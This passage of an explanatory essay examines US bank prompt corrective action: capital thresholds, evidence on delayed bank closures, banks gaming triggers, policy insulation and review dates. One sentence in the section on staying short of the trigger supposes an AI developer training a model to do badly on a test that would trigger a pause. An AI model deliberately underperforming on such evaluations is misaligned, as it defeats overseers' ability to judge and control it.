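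The law Congress passed that December, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, is called prompt corrective action. It is based on a bank's capital, roughly what its owners would have left after it paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before the deposit insurer has to pay. Regulators compare capital with the bank's total assets and with its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans for more. The table gives the 2011 thresholds, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Tier 1 capital is the most dependable part of a bank's capital, mainly shareholders' equity.

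| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of total assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 | A recovery plan, usually within 45 days, and a freeze on dividends and growth |
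| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure within 90 days, with limited exceptions |

A bank that fails any one measure falls into one of the undercapitalised categories. The freeze on growth is temporary, and regulators can relax it once they have accepted the bank's plan.

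The rule also makes delay harder to justify. Regulators can choose an alternative to closure only if they explain in writing why it is better and the deposit insurer agrees. The alternative lapses after 90 days unless they renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised about a year after it first became so, they must close it unless it passes several tests of recovery and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. In 1987 Danny Wall could keep Lincoln Savings open by not acting on a recommendation to seize it. Under the 1991 rule, an official in his position would have to keep justifying that choice in writing.

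### Did the rule end the delay?

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the rule's first hard test. GAO found that between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the thresholds and 270 of them failed, all at a loss to the deposit insurer. Another 25 banks failed without first crossing a threshold. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at the failed banks that had crossed a threshold and 29.1% at those that hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' condition, the difference was one to three percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

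That comparison can't show what would have happened without the rule. Regulators told GAO that the rule had helped state officials close banks despite political pressure, and that the 90 days' notice gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and offer more for it. Economists at the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that the deposit insurer's losses were much larger in 2007–13 than in 1986–92, before the rule took effect. They suggest that the rule's reliance on accounting figures may be one reason. But the two crises differed in other ways, so the larger losses don't prove that the rule failed.

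The evidence that the trigger comes late is stronger. Regulators had put more than 80% of the failed banks they reviewed on watch lists, typically about 21 months before failure. Yet nearly half of the banks that crossed a threshold and failed had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. The rule also set off few false alarms, since only 30 of the 569 banks that triggered it were open and off the regulators' problem list at the end of the period. Higher thresholds would have caught more banks in time, but also more that were going to recover.

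*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that only about 25% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced prompt corrective action. The study counted formal enforcement actions, while GAO counted every bank whose reported capital fell below a threshold, so the findings are compatible. Many banks became critically undercapitalised only just before they failed, which left regulators little time to issue an order.

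The trigger is late partly because banks can put off reporting losses. In the five years before failure, a bank's capital typically fell by about 9% of its assets. About 4 of those 9 percentage points came from revisions to accounts the bank had already filed, and these revisions rose sharply after examiners visited. When a bank crosses the threshold thus depends partly on how hard its examiners push it to report losses, even though the threshold looks automatic. The rule therefore moved some of the regulators' discretion from closing banks to measuring their capital.

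Correia and colleagues tested the effect of stricter examiners by comparing banks whose examinations alternated between federal and state officials. Federal examiners tend to be stricter, and chance largely determined which banks had them early in the crisis. The banks that had them reported more losses and paid smaller dividends. Those that failed were closed about a year sooner, with losses about 9% lower relative to assets. Some of the saving probably came from closing healthier banks, and banks under stricter examiners also lent less. Still, a year's difference under the same law shows that the rule left officials plenty of room to delay.

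### Staying just short of the trigger

Officials at the deposit insurer told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Real capital makes a bank safer, but a bank can also stay above the thresholds by putting off a write-down, which hides the danger and delays the regulators' response. Similarly, many of the false pollution readings in Gujarat were just below the legal limit.

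A trigger encourages this behaviour when changing the measurement is easier than reducing the danger. Suppose a bank is about to cross a threshold, which would cost it 20. It could raise capital at a cost of 15, or delay a write-down and face a 10% chance of a penalty of 50, for an expected cost of 5. It will delay the write-down unless the chance of being caught rises above 30%. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do badly on a test on which a high score would trigger a pause.

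The bank rule partly protects against this. Its penalties increase in steps, so a bank has less to gain by staying just above any one line. Regulators who find a bank unsafe may also treat it as if it were in a lower category, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. But they have to choose to use that power, which brings back the hesitation Congress wanted to remove.

Using several indicators would make the line harder to avoid. GAO built a model from measures such as bad loans, earnings and easily sold assets. For banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold, the estimated chance of failure within a year was about 20% in early 2008, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. However, GAO tested these measures before they had legal consequences, and banks would have more reason to manipulate them if they became triggers.

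### Making a policy hard to repeal

An overseer that expects to lose power can try to make its policy outlast it. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that American interest groups do this by writing detailed statutes, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. His examples include the federal agencies for environmental and consumer protection created in the early 1970s. These methods make an agency harder to sabotage but also harder to run well.

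*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) models who should accept that trade-off. In the earlier example of two parties, a party's own policy is worth 1 a year by itself and 0.6 alongside its rival's. Suppose the party now in office can make its policy permanent, but doing so makes the policy less effective. Its rival repeals whatever it can, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A party that expects to hold office 80% of the time should make the policy permanent only if the policy would keep at least 88% of its value. For a party that expects to hold office 50% of the time, the threshold is 67%. At 20% of the time, it is only 39%, so the party should make the policy permanent even if that destroys 60% of its value.

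De Figueiredo points out that weak groups' policies will therefore work worse than their rivals', which may seem to confirm that those groups govern badly. With these numbers, the two parties can keep leaving each other's policies alone only if neither expects to hold office more than about 56% of the time.

The protection also works only where repealing a law is hard, as in the United States, where several institutions can block a repeal. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can usually undo the protection along with the policy.

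Rigid rules can also stop successors from using better information. Suppose an overseer with a belief of 0.50 is about to leave office. A law that requires intervention next year whatever happens would result in a loss of 40, the same as intervening today. A law that requires intervention only after an alarm from the 80% signal would reduce the loss to 30. But if a conscientious successor would have a 95% signal, leaving the decision open would reduce it to 22.5. The law tied to the weaker signal is better only if the chance that the successor would ignore the evidence and do nothing is more than 27%.

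The 2000 law that took most private derivatives out of the CFTC's control shows the danger of binding later officials, because it still applied after they had seen the 2008 crisis.

### Setting a date to decide again

Molk and Rowell (2016) argue in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline* that each regulatory decision should take account of the ones that will follow. Early rules change an industry in ways that later regulators can't simply undo, which Molk and Rowell call "vestigial effects". But later regulators know more. A rule is easier to revise if it requires firms to collect data from the start, but it may become entrenched if it leads them to build expensive equipment around it.

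The best date for a review depends on how fast evidence and authority are changing. Suppose a review would have a 60% signal after one month, an 80% signal after six months, and a 95% signal after a year. The table gives the average loss for an overseer with a belief of 0.50. Acting now would lose 40.

| Monthly chance of losing authority | Review after 1 month | Review after 6 months | Review after 12 months |
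|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40.2 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| 5% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 39.4 | 42.2 |

At a 2% hazard, the overseer should wait for the best evidence. At 10%, the six-month review is only slightly better than acting now, and the later review is worse. An annual review may therefore suit an agency with secure powers but not one that could lose them within months.

A review date is also of little use if nothing happens when officials ignore it. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that about two-thirds of American regulations have never been updated. An expiry date forces a decision, but officials may decide to carry on as before. Parts of the USA Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire in 2005, and Congress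 extended them several times. Legislators may have thought the powers were still needed, so the extensions don't prove that the reviews were a formality. But an overseer planning to rely on an expiry date should ask who will want an extension, and whether that group will be stronger by then.

### When each official serves only briefly

In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) of the Toulouse School of Economics and the International Finance Corporation study what happens when nobody stays in charge long enough to carry out a plan. In their model, an activity such as burning fossil fuels brings benefits but adds to a stock of pollution. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe may occur at any time. The tipping point may be at zero, in which case society has already passed it, or at a known higher level. Nobody can tell which until the stock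 reaches the higher level.

Quiet years are good news here, as they can be for an overseer that is still in control. If society initially assigns a probability of 0.50 to having already passed the tipping point, and passing it creates a catastrophe hazard of 0.1 a year, ten years without a catastrophe lower that probability to 0.27.

A planner who stayed in charge would limit the activity for two reasons. Pollution brings society closer to the higher tipping point, and going slowly gives society more quiet years to learn from before it gets there. Guillouet and Martimort replace the planner with a succession of officials who can each commit only for a moment. Each takes office with the same fixed belief and ignores what the quiet years have shown. They still worry about the higher tipping point but neglect the value of learning, so they allow too much activity early on.

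The remedy depends on how the officials are biased. If they are too pessimistic, a legal cap on early activity helps, at least when the higher tipping point is very near or very far, because officials who think society has already passed the tipping point see little reason to hold back. Officials who are too optimistic that society hasn't passed it may be too cautious, so a minimum level of activity may be better. An overseer that knows its successors will be biased, but not in which direction, can't tell from the model whether to set a maximum or a minimum. The model also gives no estimate of how strict the limit should be in practice.

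Guillouet and Martimort suggest that institutions have less need for blunt limits if they pass on what they have learned to each new official. The American bank rule is meant to do this. When a failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurer, an inspector general must publish a report on why it happened and how to prevent another.

But passing on information doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. GAO found in 1991, and repeated in 2007, that a bank's capital tends to fall after its other problems appear. In 2011 it recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers. According to the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, they had not done so by March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in a run. The bank had counted as well capitalised at the end of 2022 because its official capital left out large losses on unsold bonds. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) still found weaknesses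 in how two of the regulators escalate concerns about a bank.
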